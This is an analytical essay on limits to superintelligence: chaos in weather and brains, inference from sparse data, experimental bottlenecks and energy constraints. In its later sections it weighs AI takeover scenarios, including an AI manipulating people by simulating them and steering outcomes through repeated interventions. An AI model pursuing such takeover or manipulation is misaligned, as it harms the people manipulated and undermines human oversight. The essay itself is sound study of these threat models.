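*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the two-week limit on weather prediction to 1966, when Jule Charney and colleagues found that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. From this they extrapolated a limit of about two weeks. If errors of every size grew at that rate, measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more accurately would add 50 days to the limit.

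The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that better measurement can extend weather forecasts only so far, because errors in small weather systems grow faster than errors in large ones. An error about a single thundercloud can grow large within hours, while an error about a storm system a thousand kilometres wide takes days. Suppose, for illustration, that an error takes five days to spread from large weather systems to the very largest, and that each earlier step, between systems half as wide, takes 63% as long as the step after it. This ratio comes from a standard theory of turbulence. The steps take 5 + 3.2 + 2 + 1.3 + ... days, which never adds up to more than 13.5, so the forecast fails within two weeks however small the first error is.

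According to Selz and Craig's *Can AI‐Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, tiny errors in computer simulations of the weather grow quickly where warm air rises and water vapour condenses, then spread until they affect even the largest weather patterns after about two weeks. Meteorologists call this rapid error growth the butterfly effect.

Lorenz's 1969 model left out some important processes, and later estimates of the limit are a little longer. Vonich and Hakim cite one study in which cutting today's measurement errors tenfold would extend forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. In other simulations, errors stopped growing after 17 days outside the tropics and after more than 20 days within them. The best AI forecasts now stay useful for nine or ten days. If these estimates are right, a superintelligence could forecast the weather only about twice as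 far ahead as existing systems do, a much tighter bound than Lloyd's or Landauer's.

### A claim of 30 days

Vonich and Hakim dispute the limit. They used GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model that learned to forecast from decades of past weather. For 732 starting times in 2020, they ran a forecast, compared it with the actual weather, and calculated which changes to the starting state would reduce the error. They made those changes and repeated the process hundreds of times.

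The final changes were about as large as the usual errors in measuring the atmosphere, but they cut the error at ten days by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. Vonich and Hakim also adjusted 61 of the forecasts to match 32 days of weather. These forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days and showed some detectable skill for 33. They infer that the atmosphere's large-scale patterns are predictable at least this far ahead, and that small errors may affect those patterns only weakly.

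The evidence is weaker than these figures make it look. The method adjusted roughly ten million numbers in the starting state to fit the weather that actually followed, and some of the changes probably compensated for flaws in GraphCast instead of correcting the measurements. Vonich and Hakim tested this by giving the adjusted starting states to Pangu-Weather, Huawei's weather model. The changes reduced four-day forecast error by 62% in GraphCast but by only 21% in Pangu-Weather.

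The forecasts also didn't keep their advantage for long after the period of weather that Vonich and Hakim had used to adjust them. Those matched to 14 days of weather lost it near day 30, about 16 days after that period ended, and those matched to 32 days lost it around day 37, about five days after. An ordinary forecast started on day 14 might have done about as well as the first group.

Some of the changes do look like real corrections. On average they strengthened the circulation of air between the equator and the subtropics, which other studies suggest the standard weather records underestimate. But Vonich and Hakim acknowledge that nobody has a way to find such starting states before the weather happens.

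### AI models without a butterfly effect

Another difficulty is that AI weather models may be more predictable than the weather. In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) started an AI model from several almost identical states. The differences grew only slowly, with no sign of a butterfly effect. They tested more models in 2026, and none reproduced the effect in a physically consistent way. Some showed fast early growth, but only because of numerical noise.

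*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) examined four newer models that produce many possible forecasts instead of one. Errors spread to larger scales as they should, but the models poorly reproduced the rapid early growth of small errors. This evidence comes from a single five-day period in 2021. The failure was clearest in one model, because the other three began with small-scale errors that were already close to their maximum size.

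Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that AI models can miss the rapid growth of small errors because their training data leave out the smallest and fastest motions. The models can learn how clouds and gusts affect the weather on average without learning how quickly errors grow at those scales. Pangu-Weather has versions that forecast in steps of 24 hours or one hour. Small errors grow slowly in the 24-hour version, whose forecasts stay useful for 9.3 days, but fast in the one-hour version, whose forecasts stay useful for only two days.

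Part of that drop may come from errors that build up over 24 times as many steps. But Hassanzadeh and colleagues found the same pattern in a simple artificial system, where they could control the data the AI received. More complete data made the AI behave more like the system and forecast it less accurately.

If AI models lack the butterfly effect, their long forecasts can't show that the real atmosphere lacks it too. Vonich and Hakim reply that they compared their forecasts with real weather, and that the missing effect may not be a flaw if small errors matter little to large patterns. The forecast limit could be three or four weeks for the largest patterns, but these results give no reason to expect day-by-day forecasts months ahead.

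These AI models forecast the weather using about 40 years of records, which also refutes an older claim that forecasting from past weather alone is impossible. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take 10³⁰ years of records. That estimate assumed that a forecaster has to find a past day almost identical to today, but a neural network can learn general patterns from days that are quite different.

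### Chaos in the brain

Some accounts of dangerous AI suppose that a superintelligence could simulate a person, try out thousands of messages on the simulation, and send the one that works best. Heninger and Johnson argue that if the brain is chaotic, the simulation would soon stop matching the person. They conclude that precise, long-term control of a human would be harder than these accounts suggest.

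*Chaos in Humans* (2023), written for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collects evidence of chaos in nervous systems. Single neurons can behave chaotically. The standard equations for a squid's giant nerve fibre allow steady, rhythmic or chaotic activity, and experiments have shown all three, though some used unnatural stimulation. In a small network of guinea-pig neurons, uncertainty doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds.

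Sense organs can move in and out of chaos. When a light flashes fewer than nine times a second, the retina of a salamander or a human responds to every flash in the same way. Above nine flashes a second, only every other response is the same, and above 12 only every fourth. Above 15 the responses become chaotic, and people say the light flickers. In rabbits, the part of the brain that handles smell is normally chaotic but settles into a regular rhythm when the animal smells something familiar.

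The evidence for chaos in the whole brain is less clear, because researchers disagree about whether electrical recordings of normal brain activity show chaos or noise. Recordings of epileptic seizures are clearly chaotic, and their uncertainty doubles every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. At that rate, a simulation that started with an error of one part in a thousand would fail after ten doublings, or three to five seconds. Making the starting error a thousand times smaller would add only another three to five seconds. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) puts the limit on prediction at about one second, but a few seconds would hardly be more useful to a manipulator.

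An unpredictable brain might still be controllable if the controller could correct each error before it grew. AI Impacts argues that this depends on where the uncertainty comes from. If the brain amplifies the random motion of its atoms until it affects behaviour, a controller would have to make atom-sized corrections inside the person's head. But if the atomic noise averages out at some level in between, such as the firing of neurons, only outside disturbances would matter, and a manipulator could supply those. Heninger and Johnson think the brain probably amplifies atomic noise in some parts and in some circumstances, but they can't show it.

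They also call the claim that all human behaviour is unpredictable "clearly false", and they found the evidence on the brain less clear than they had hoped. It is hard to prove that a system with many variables is chaotic, and people can sometimes remove the chaos from a system or choose which chaotic pattern it follows. They suggest checking how well humans can brainwash each other, but hadn't yet done so.

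Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that intelligence helps less with long-term goals than with short-term ones, so people with specialised AI tools could compete with a superintelligence. Heninger and Johnson discuss this argument and think chaos may narrow the gap between people and a superintelligence. But they doubt that chaos closes the gap, because people are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable.

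### Habits and averages

Chaos in neurons need not make a person's behaviour unpredictable. If someone works regular hours, a colleague can predict fairly reliably that they will be at their desk tomorrow morning, even though that is about 200,000 error-doubling times away at the rate measured in seizures. The prediction works because the person wants to get to work and will make up for a late breakfast or a missed bus. Their precise thoughts on the way may be impossible to predict, but a manipulator seldom needs to know them.

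Averages can also stay predictable when individual events are not. Suppose a fraudster sends 10,000 messages and each has a 1% chance of fooling its recipient. Nobody can predict which recipients will be fooled, but the fraudster can plan on about 100 victims without simulating anyone's brain. If the recipients decide independently, the total will be between about 80 and 120 in 95% of cases.

Heninger and Johnson agree that the statistics of simple chaotic systems are often predictable, and that a superintelligence might predict them better than people do. They add that in some systems the statistics themselves change unpredictably, and that the brain may be one of them. This could make it hard to forecast even the probability of a person's long-term reaction to something entirely new. The difficulty matters less for an AI that can try different approaches on many people and keep whatever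 works.

An AI can think as well as a person without thinking the same thoughts as any particular person. This weakens AI Impacts' further suggestion that chaos could make human-level AI harder to build because a faithful copy of a brain might have to include very fine detail. A copy can stop matching its original without becoming less intelligent, just as a weather simulation still produces realistic storms after it no longer matches the real weather.

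### Control in place of prediction

The pinball calculation assumes that nobody touches the ball after the launch. Suppose instead that a machine uses a camera to measure the ball's position to within 0.1 millimetres after every bounce and nudges it back on course. The error grows to about 0.5 millimetres by the next bounce, before the machine corrects it again. A forecaster with the same camera loses track of the ball after about three bounces, but the machine can keep it on course indefinitely.

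Since each bounce multiplies the error by five, the machine needs at least log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of new information per bounce. The forecaster needs the same amount per bounce, but must get it all from one measurement at the start. For 100 bounces, that would mean measuring the ball's position to about 70 decimal places, which is physically impossible.

Engineers already control many unstable systems in this way. Fusion reactors use fast-acting magnets to hold a plasma that would otherwise quickly hit the walls. Sometimes control doesn't need measurement. For example, a rigid pendulum will balance upside down if its pivot vibrates up and down fast enough.

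Sensitivity to small changes can even help a controller, because a small push in the right place has a large effect. In the 1980s NASA used very little fuel to send its ISEE-3 spacecraft to a comet, partly by making small course changes where the spacecraft's path was most sensitive to them.

Heninger points out that skilled pinball players catch the ball on a flipper, aim it up a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flipper, and avoid the parts of the table where it bounces chaotically. He takes this as evidence that chaos limits skill, because players have to avoid it. But it also shows that being unable to predict the ball's path doesn't limit how high players can score.

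To control a chaotic system, a controller has to know which push will work, be able to make it, and repeat it before other disturbances take over. The mathematician John von Neumann hoped in the 1950s that computers would let people control the weather, but people still can't do much more than seed clouds. AI Impacts estimates that controlling the weather would take new adjustments every day. Controlling people is harder in another way, because they may notice the attempt and resist. Still, a manipulator in a conversation can watch each reaction and adjust the next sentence, which takes much less foresight than scripting the whole conversation.

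### Which plans chaos rules out

If chaos prevented planning, it would prevent human planning too. People can't predict the weather a month ahead, but they run farms and airlines by storing grain, carrying spare fuel and changing plans when a storm arrives. A sceptic who claims that a superintelligence could do little better would have to show that people have already found most of the world's useful regularities, or that every route to the AI's goal depends on an unpredictable event, and neither follows from chaos theory. AI Impacts anticipates part of this objection and answers that brains are only sometimes chaotic. This is true, but it weakens the case that a superintelligence couldn't manipulate people.

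The argument is strongest against stories in which an AI foresees everything. AI Impacts describes one in which an AI's remark slightly changes a person's tone of voice in their next conversation, setting off a chain of events that ends with factories able to kill everyone. No intelligence could reliably plan such a chain, because an error at any chaotic step would grow until the later steps failed. A plan that relied on predicting a particular battle, market movement or human decision months ahead would fail for the same reason.

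Chaos limits an AI much more if it must deliver a complete plan in advance than if it can watch events and respond. To use unpredictability as a safeguard, people would have to restrict the AI's access to new information or its ability to act on it. An AI with both could still pursue a goal through chaotic events, but it would have to keep intervening, and each intervention would give people another chance to notice it.

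## Inference from few observations, and the need for experiments

A machine that keeps a pinball on course needs only a few bits of information per bounce. In *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky (2008) claimed that a superintelligence could learn far more from very little data. He wrote that if it watched a falling apple through a webcam, it would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame and have it "under direct consideration", though it might still prefer Newton's theory. It might guess general relativity from the first frame if it could see a bent blade of grass.

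People still argue about this claim because it bears on how much an AI could work out by thought alone. An AI that could infer nearly everything it needed from existing data would not have to wait for experiments, so a takeoff in software could quickly lead to new physical technologies.

### A message in the stars

The apple example appears in the moral of a short story by Yudkowsky. On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, astronomers see stars brighten and dim, one each second. The pattern delivers about four million bits in a month and a half, and scientists spend the next ten years analysing it. It is a message from the inhabitants of another universe. The scientists eventually work out that universe's physics and outwit the senders within three of the senders' days. Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used his observations very inefficiently, so a smarter and faster mind could learn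 much more from the same ones.

Even in the story, the scientists need more data several times. After ten years, two theories still fit the first message, and it takes a second message to rule one out. The third message forces a major revision of the other. Later the humans read the senders' physics papers, and so learn from experiments others have done.

### Evidence in bits

Suppose somebody picks a number from 1 to 1,024. Each yes-or-no answer can halve the possibilities, so ten answers, or ten bits, are enough to identify the number. Observations seldom rule out a theory so cleanly, so a Bayesian reasoner adjusts probabilities instead. If an observation is eight times as likely under one theory as under its rival, it multiplies the odds in favor of the first theory by eight, which is three bits of evidence.

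The reasoner also needs starting probabilities, or priors. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed basing them on simplicity. His method treats each theory as a computer program that outputs predicted observations, and gives a program of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so every extra bit halves the weight. The method discards programs whose output doesn't match the actual observations, then predicts the next one by combining the remaining programs' predictions in proportion to their weights.

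The method learns quickly, making at most n wrong predictions if a program of n bits generates everything the reasoner sees. The programs' weights add up to at most 1 at the start, and each time the weighted majority predicts the next bit wrongly, at least half the remaining weight is eliminated. The true program always keeps its weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so this can happen at most n times. No real computer can run the method, because it would have to try every possible program, including those that never finish. Yudkowsky uses it as an upper bound on what any mind could learn from its observations.

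His claim seems to fall well within the bound. A webcam frame of 1,280 by 720 pixels, with 24 bits per pixel, holds about 22 million bits, so three frames hold about 66 million. Nobody knows the length of the shortest program for general relativity, but one guess is less than a kilobyte, or 8,000 bits. If that guess is right, three frames hold over 8,000 times as many bits as the theory.

But Solomonoff's guarantee covers predictions, not explanations, so a reasoner could predict every later frame correctly with a program that has nothing to do with gravity.

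### Why raw bits are the wrong measure

Most of the 66 million bits record the colours of the scene and the electronic noise in the camera. The relevant measure for learning about gravity is mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The result of rolling a die is uncertain by log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. Learning whether the number is even or odd leaves three possibilities, or about 1.6 bits, so the mutual information is one bit. A photograph of the next room may hold millions of bits and have no mutual information with the roll.

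In a 2023 critique, the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal gives the example of a 400-megapixel camera in a dark room with its lens cap on, which provides hardly more information than an old Game Boy camera would.

The data-processing inequality is a theorem that no processing can increase mutual information. If X affects Z only through Y, then Z can contain no more information about X than Y does:

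I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y).

Someone who knows only that a die roll came up even has one bit of information about the roll, and more calculation can't increase that. Thinking is a kind of processing, so the data processing inequality applies to a superintelligence too. It might find patterns in the data that people have missed, but it can't extract information the data don't contain.

A third idea is identifiability. A quantity is identifiable if enough data of the available kind could determine its value. In Newton's theory, an apple falls with an acceleration of GM/R², where G is the strength of gravity and M and R are the Earth's mass and radius. If the Earth were twice as heavy and gravity half as strong, the apple would fall in the same way. A longer video would give a more precise measurement of the acceleration but could never separate G from M. When two theories predict the same observations,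 those observations cannot shift the odds between them from their prior values, however clever the reasoner is.

Yudkowsky accepts these limits. He writes that one bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, and that it reveals nothing about a quantity it isn't correlated with. But he argues that the limits leave much room above human ability. He points out that the power of a supernova is also bounded, but a flame-retardant suit won't protect anyone from it. He is right that people fall far short of Solomonoff's bound, but this doesn't show that three frames of an apple contain evidence for general relativity.

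### What the frames could show

At 30 frames per second, a falling apple drops 1.1 centimetres further between the second and third frames than between the first and second, which gives an estimate of its acceleration. Three frames can't show whether the acceleration is constant, because any three positions fit some constant acceleration, but a fourth frame could test this.

A reasoner could not distinguish Einstein's theory from Newton's with any number of such frames. At the Earth's surface, their predictions differ by about one part in a billion, which is less than a tenth of the width of an atom over three frames. The reasoner also doesn't know in advance how strong gravity is, so it could explain even that difference as slightly stronger gravity.

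titotal argues that the video would not even lead to Newton's theory. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, the ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or objects might speed up naturally unless something stops them. Newton's explanation requires an object off screen that is 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in view. A reasoner that prefers simple explanations would have little reason to choose it.

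A second apple would make things worse, because the two would fall side by side without visibly attracting each other. Two apples of 0.1 kilograms, half a metre apart, pull on each other with a force of 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons, and a gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times as hard. Each apple accelerates at 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared and moves 1.3 nanometres in ten seconds. Alone in empty space, they would take about 30 hours to meet. titotal gives an acceleration about a tenth as large and a time of five days, but the corrected figures support the same conclusion.

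More video would improve precision very slowly. If one frame shows an apple's position to within a millimetre, averaging out the random errors to reach a nanometre would take a trillion frames, or about a thousand years of video. This assumes that the errors are independent. As titotal points out, two falling apples may disturb the air and push each other slightly together, and averaging would not remove this bias.

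Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational attraction between objects in a laboratory in 1798. He used lead balls of about 160 kilograms, which made the force tens of thousands of times stronger than between apples. He hung smaller balls from a wire that twisted under a tiny force, and enclosed the apparatus to keep out draughts. Ordinary video does not capture such data by accident.

### How much can priors supply?

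titotal reads the claim as saying that the frames would make Newton's theory very likely and Einstein's reasonably likely. Yudkowsky's words are weaker. He says only that a superintelligence would consider general relativity. But Solomonoff's method gives some weight to every theory before it sees a single frame, so if any weight counts as consideration, the claim is true and says nothing about apples. It becomes interesting only if the theory makes a fairly short list.

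General relativity's starting probability would depend on the length of its program. If it took 10 more bits to write than Newton's theory, it would start out about a thousand times less likely than Newton's theory. With 100 more bits, it would start out about 10³⁰ times less likely. Both theories fit the frames equally well, so the frames would not change that ratio.

People disagree about whether Newton's or Einstein's theory of gravity is simpler. Newton's law takes fewer symbols in a school textbook, but Einstein's equations are also short in the right notation, and a superintelligence might find their mathematics as natural as we find ordinary geometry. A program's length also depends on the programming language. Changing the language adds at most a fixed number of bits, which plentiful data normally outweigh. But when two theories predict the same data, the data can't outweigh those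 bits, so the choice of language could decide which theory gets more weight.

titotal's spaceship example gives the weaker claim some support. In Newton's theory it is a coincidence that heavy and light apples fall at the same rate. Einstein suspected that it was not, because objects in an accelerating spaceship would do the same, and this idea led him to general relativity. A mind that already knew the mathematics of curved space might make the same connection after watching two apples. It would then have a promising guess, and would need other observations to find out whether the guess was right.

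The weights also favour narrow explanations when the data are narrow. A program that outputs the video needs a description of the apple, the light and the camera, whatever laws it uses. To produce the fall, it can add either a planet and a law of gravity or a shorter rule that the red patch moves down faster and faster. If the camera also recorded the Moon and the tides, one law could replace several such rules, and the program with gravity in it might become the shortest. Newton compared the Moon with a falling apple. The Moon is 60 times as far from the Earth's centre and its acceleration is 3,600 times smaller, which fits a force that weakens with the square of the distance. Observing the Moon gave better evidence for this law than observing any number of extra apples would have.

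titotal's post shows a picture of an apple and another of some grass, and then reveals that both are computer-generated. The software behind them contained neither theory of gravity. Some defenders reply that the pictures still came from somewhere, and that a superintelligence could work out which physical laws allow a world with apples and people who draw them. Perhaps it could, but the knowledge would then come from an enormous calculation about possible universes, with the three frames contributing very little.

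As titotal admits, no real AI would have so little data. An AI with internet access could look up general relativity, but it would still need new observations to answer questions for which nobody has collected the right data.

### What more intelligence can't speed up

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, tries to identify those questions. He imagines an AI equivalent to millions of copies of a mind smarter than a Nobel Prize winner, each thinking 10 to 100 times faster than a person, and asks what would limit its progress. He thinks intelligence can stop being the limiting factor, just as more pilots don't help an air force that has run out of planes.

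Dario Amodei's essay "Machines of Loving Grace" lists five factors that limit what advanced AI can achieve. Cells, animals and machines work at their own speed, and many experiments have to wait for earlier results. Some fields lack data. Some systems are chaotic or too complex to predict. Laws and people's habits hold back many projects. The laws of physics also impose limits, such as the speed of light and the minimum energy for erasing a bit.

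Particle physics is his example of missing data. Physicists have plenty of theories but too few results from accelerators to choose between them, and he doubts that superintelligent physicists would do much better, except by building a bigger accelerator sooner. Getting such data can take decades. Theorists proposed the Higgs boson in 1964, but their theory did not predict its mass, and experimenters found it in 2012, after building the largest accelerator in the world.

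Other experiments are slow because the process they study is slow. Suppose a project needs 20 rounds of mouse experiments that take three months each, with a month of thought between rounds. The project would take more than six and a half years, and an AI that needed no time to think would still take five.

A better researcher might need fewer rounds of experiments. For example, suppose one of 1,000 samples is contaminated and a test takes a week. Testing the samples one at a time could take 19 years. Testing a mixture of half the samples, then repeatedly halving the suspect group, would find the bad one within ten weeks. A faster method is to number the samples in binary and prepare ten mixtures, one for each binary digit, each containing all the samples that have a 1 in that place. The ten mixtures can be tested simultaneously, and the results give the bad sample's number in a single week.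 No method can guarantee finding it with fewer than ten yes-or-no tests, because identifying one of 1,000 samples takes almost ten bits of information and each test provides at most one. Nor can any method take less than the week needed for a single test.

This works because the researcher knows all the possible answers in advance. When an experiment reveals something nobody had thought of, the next experiment has to wait for that result.

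Amodei also argues that better drugs would need shorter trials, because much of the slowness of clinical trials comes from testing drugs that barely work. By the usual statistical standards, showing that a drug cuts the yearly risk of death from 10% to 9% takes about 27,000 patients. Showing a cut to 5% takes fewer than 900. An AI that found more effective drugs could therefore test them faster, although it would still have to wait for any side effects that take years to appear.

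He expects AI to make the most important biological discoveries at least ten times faster, achieving 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. He is "very skeptical" that it could achieve 100 years of progress in one, since too many experiments would have to work the first time. He argues that intelligence is now the bottleneck, mainly because a few researchers make many of the major discoveries, often years later than they could have. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, for some 25 years before anyone turned it into a gene-editing tool. This is reasonable evidence that existing data contain overlooked discoveries, but it doesn't show how many, and the tenfold figure is his guess.

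Several LessWrong readers thought Amodei's essay underestimated AI, arguing that AI would not stop at slightly above human level and that nobody could be sure any of his bottlenecks was unavoidable. One suggested that humanlike robots could speed up laboratory work at least tenfold. Amodei partly agrees, because he expects intelligence to find ways round most of these limits in time, for instance by replacing animal experiments with experiments on cells. But many robots would have to be built before they could run many laboratories, and faster laboratory work would not shorten experiments that depend on how quickly mice age.

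These delays affect AI research less because its experiments run on computers. A takeoff in software could therefore get far ahead of progress in medicine or materials.

### Simulation in place of experiments

If an AI knows the relevant laws, it can sometimes calculate the result of an experiment instead of doing it. Computational physics, titotal's field, shows how much can be calculated this way. A material's band gap is a range of energies that its electrons can't have, and it determines the colour of an LED and the light that a solar cell absorbs. Physicists have known the governing equation for a century, but solving it exactly is usually impractical, as in Naam's example from chemistry. An exact description of the 28 electrons in a small unit of salt would take about 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, even on a coarse grid with ten points in each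 direction.

The table gives rough times on a 128-core supercomputer for LDA, a fast approximation whose running time grows with the cube of the number of electrons, and GW, a more accurate one whose running time grows with the fourth power.

| Electrons | Fast method | More accurate method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

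If computing improved by a factor of 10¹², Forethought's central estimate for software, the calculation in the bottom right corner would take less than a second. The same increase in memory would make room for only four more electrons in the exact description. So a superintelligence could run today's approximations on much larger systems, but they would be no more accurate. In a 2006 comparison, a good version of the slower method was wrong by 7% for calcium oxide, 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide, while the fast one was often wrong by a factor of two.

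A superintelligence might discover better approximations, and quantum computers may help with some of these problems. Nobody knows how accurate a practical method could become. The AI would also need to know what to simulate. A real block of silicon contains impurities that alter its behaviour, and somebody has to measure them.

Stephen Wolfram argues in *Can AI Solve Science?* that there is no shortcut to predicting some systems, even when their laws are fully known. He treats physical processes as computations and holds that no predictor, human or AI, can consistently do more sophisticated computations than nature does. One must therefore follow such a system step by step to find out what it will do. This is a principle he proposes rather than a theorem about every physical system, and it applies most strongly to exact details. Engineers can still predict the pressure of a gas without following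 its molecules.

Rough simulations still save a lot of laboratory work. Suppose a company screens 10,000 candidate materials with three calculations, each slower and more accurate than the last. If each calculation eliminates 90% of the remaining candidates, the laboratory has to make only ten. Errors in the calculations do little harm as long as the best material is among those ten.

A large collection of earlier experimental results can also substitute for a new experiment. AlphaFold, for example, learned from proteins whose structures had already been measured. This works where the new case resembles the old ones, but somebody has to do the original measurements.

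### A discovery in existing data

A case from September 2026 shows this division of labour. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes a search for unusual proteins in a DNA database. The company's scientists asked its AI model, Claude, for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, 950 copies of Claude worked for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for the enzyme and chose 20 for closer study. Anthropic says this would have taken an expert weeks or months.

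One copy of Claude noticed short repeated pieces of DNA next to two genes in viruses that infect bacteria. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, so it might lead to another way of editing genes, but nobody knows what the system does. Human scientists did all the laboratory work, and the first experiments only suggest that the system might be programmable. An outside geneticist quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* said the results were interesting but did not demonstrate gene editing.

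It is also unclear how much Claude found by itself. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had just finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, says his unpublished research describes essentially the same finding. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its work with Claude. If that work influenced the search, Claude needed less insight than the announcement implied. Otherwise, a person and an AI independently found the same pattern in existing data, which supports Amodei's view that anyone who looks hard enough can make discoveries from such data.

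The search took less than a day, but weeks later the enzymes' function was still unknown. The mathematical results that OpenAI and Anthropic announced that autumn did not require such a wait, because a computer can check a formal proof without a laboratory.

### How hard is each technology?

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that people have thought carefully about how capable AI might become but hardly at all about how difficult particular technologies are. It quotes the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who expects a civilisation of superhuman AIs to develop technologies such as molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel near the speed of light within a year or two. Epoch finds it plausible that AI would improve very quickly once it automated AI research, but is less sure that a shortage of good researchers is the main obstacle to building such spacecraft.

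Epoch proposes choosing one technology, defining it precisely, and estimating how long an AI would need under stated assumptions. These assumptions would include how many copies of the AI run and what machines they control. Epoch knows of only one public study of this kind, in which Damon Binder designed a simple solar power system that robots could build. He found that the system could double in size within weeks.

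To show that such forecasts can work, Epoch points to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who calculated in 1903 that liquid fuel could carry a rocket into space and that gunpowder could not. The first rocket to reach space flew 41 years later. Epoch admits that it picked successful examples. This one also shows that someone can correctly calculate what is possible without knowing when it will happen, since Tsiolkovsky could not use his equation to predict how many engines would fail before one worked.

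A superintelligence is hard to model, but Epoch AI suggests starting with a weaker case. If a billion AIs with the skill of top human experts could develop a technology in a few years, a billion smarter ones surely could. It would be harder to draw a conclusion if the expert-level AIs failed, because they might need 200 rounds of experiments where a smarter group needed only 20, and nobody has a good way to estimate that reduction. An estimate for a specific technology could at least separate the rounds that depend on slow physical processes from those that depend only on better ideas.

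## What an AI takeover would require, measured against the limits

Published takeover scenarios usually begin with many capable AIs, much like the billion expert-level AIs that Epoch suggests considering. These AIs think faster than people, have enough electricity to run, and plan and persuade well. In some scenarios they also invent new physical technology. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* lists six "cognitive superpowers" that such an AI might have: improving AI, planning, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. A scenario doesn't need all six, because an AI good enough at one might use it to gain the others.

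The table shows which limit is most likely to rule out each assumption.

| Assumption | Nearest limit | What the limit rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Many copies | Energy per operation | More than about 10¹⁵ human-speed copies per gigawatt on ordinary chips |
| Fast thinking | Signal delay | A fast, unified mind the size of a planet, but not fast copies in separate data centres |
| Electricity | Sunlight and waste heat | Power use far beyond 60 times humanity's present total, if the climate is to stay habitable |
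| Hacking | Hardness of breaking ciphers | Guessing long keys, but not exploiting faulty software or careless people |
| Planning | Chaos | Fixed plans that depend on distant events, but not plans the AI can revise |
| Persuasion | Chaos in the brain | Scripting someone's exact reactions far ahead, but not changing their mind |
| New technology | Physical law and the pace of experiments | Impossible machines, and results that arrive before the experiments finish |

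### How many workers a gigawatt could run

The number of copies is the easiest assumption to check. The computers at Amazon's New Carlisle site can draw about a gigawatt. At 10¹² FLOP per joule, slightly less than an H100 achieves on 16-bit numbers, a gigawatt gives 10²¹ FLOP per second. Carlsmith estimates that matching a human brain takes 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, so the data centre could run between 10,000 and 100 million copies at human speed.

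| Chips | If a brain needs 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | If it needs 10¹⁵ | If it needs 10¹³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's, at 10¹² FLOP/J | 10,000 | 1 million | 100 million |
| 200 times more efficient | 2 million | 200 million | 20 billion |
| At Landauer's limit | 3 × 10¹¹ | 3 × 10¹³ | 3 × 10¹⁵ |

The estimated number of AIs a single data centre could run changes 10,000-fold with the choice of brain estimate, but only about 200-fold with all the progress Ho and colleagues expect from current chip technology. Ten thousand workers would staff one large company, while 100 million would outnumber Japan's workforce. Landauer's limit is much further away, but it doesn't help to judge the danger, because even the smallest number in its row is about 40 times the world's population. A government that wanted to know how many AIs a data centre could run would learn far more from studying brains and AI software than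 from thermodynamics.

All these numbers depend on someone having software that does a person's work with no more computation than Carlsmith estimated. There would be fewer AI workers if the software were less efficient or the chips spent much of their time waiting for data. But an AI can work 168 hours a week, about four times as many as most people do.

### Byrnes's ten trillion workers

Heninger and Johnson argued that chaos puts a low ceiling on some of what a superintelligence could do. Steven Byrnes replied that it will eventually be possible to build an AI that controls trillions of robot bodies around the world and does what 10 trillion unusually smart and conscientious people would do if they worked together at 100 times human speed. In his view, an AI could far exceed present human abilities without being omniscient.

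Byrnes is right that power on this scale doesn't require unusual predictive ability, but his numbers would strain the energy supply. Ten trillion people at 100 times human speed do the work of 10¹⁵ people. If one person's work takes 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, today's chips would need 10¹⁸ watts, about six times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Chips 200 times more efficient would still need 250 times as much power as humanity uses now. The requirement would fall to a modest level, about 33 GW, only near Landauer's limit. A trillion robots at 100 watts each would add another five times humanity's current power use.

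His argument works just as well with far fewer workers. The 20 GW that AI-focused data centres used in 2025 could run about four billion human-speed workers on chips 200 times more efficient than today's. If they cooperated, they would form a workforce comparable to humanity's, even if none of them could forecast the weather better than a meteorologist. Energy limits don't determine whether such a workforce would want to take over, or whether people would notice and stop it.

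### The case against superhuman long-term planning

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman expect AI to surpass people at programming, hacking and at least parts of scientific research. But they doubt that it would have much of an advantage at planning years ahead. They think forecasts about companies and countries are reliable only over fairly short periods, because the outcomes depend on many people whose behaviour is hard to predict.

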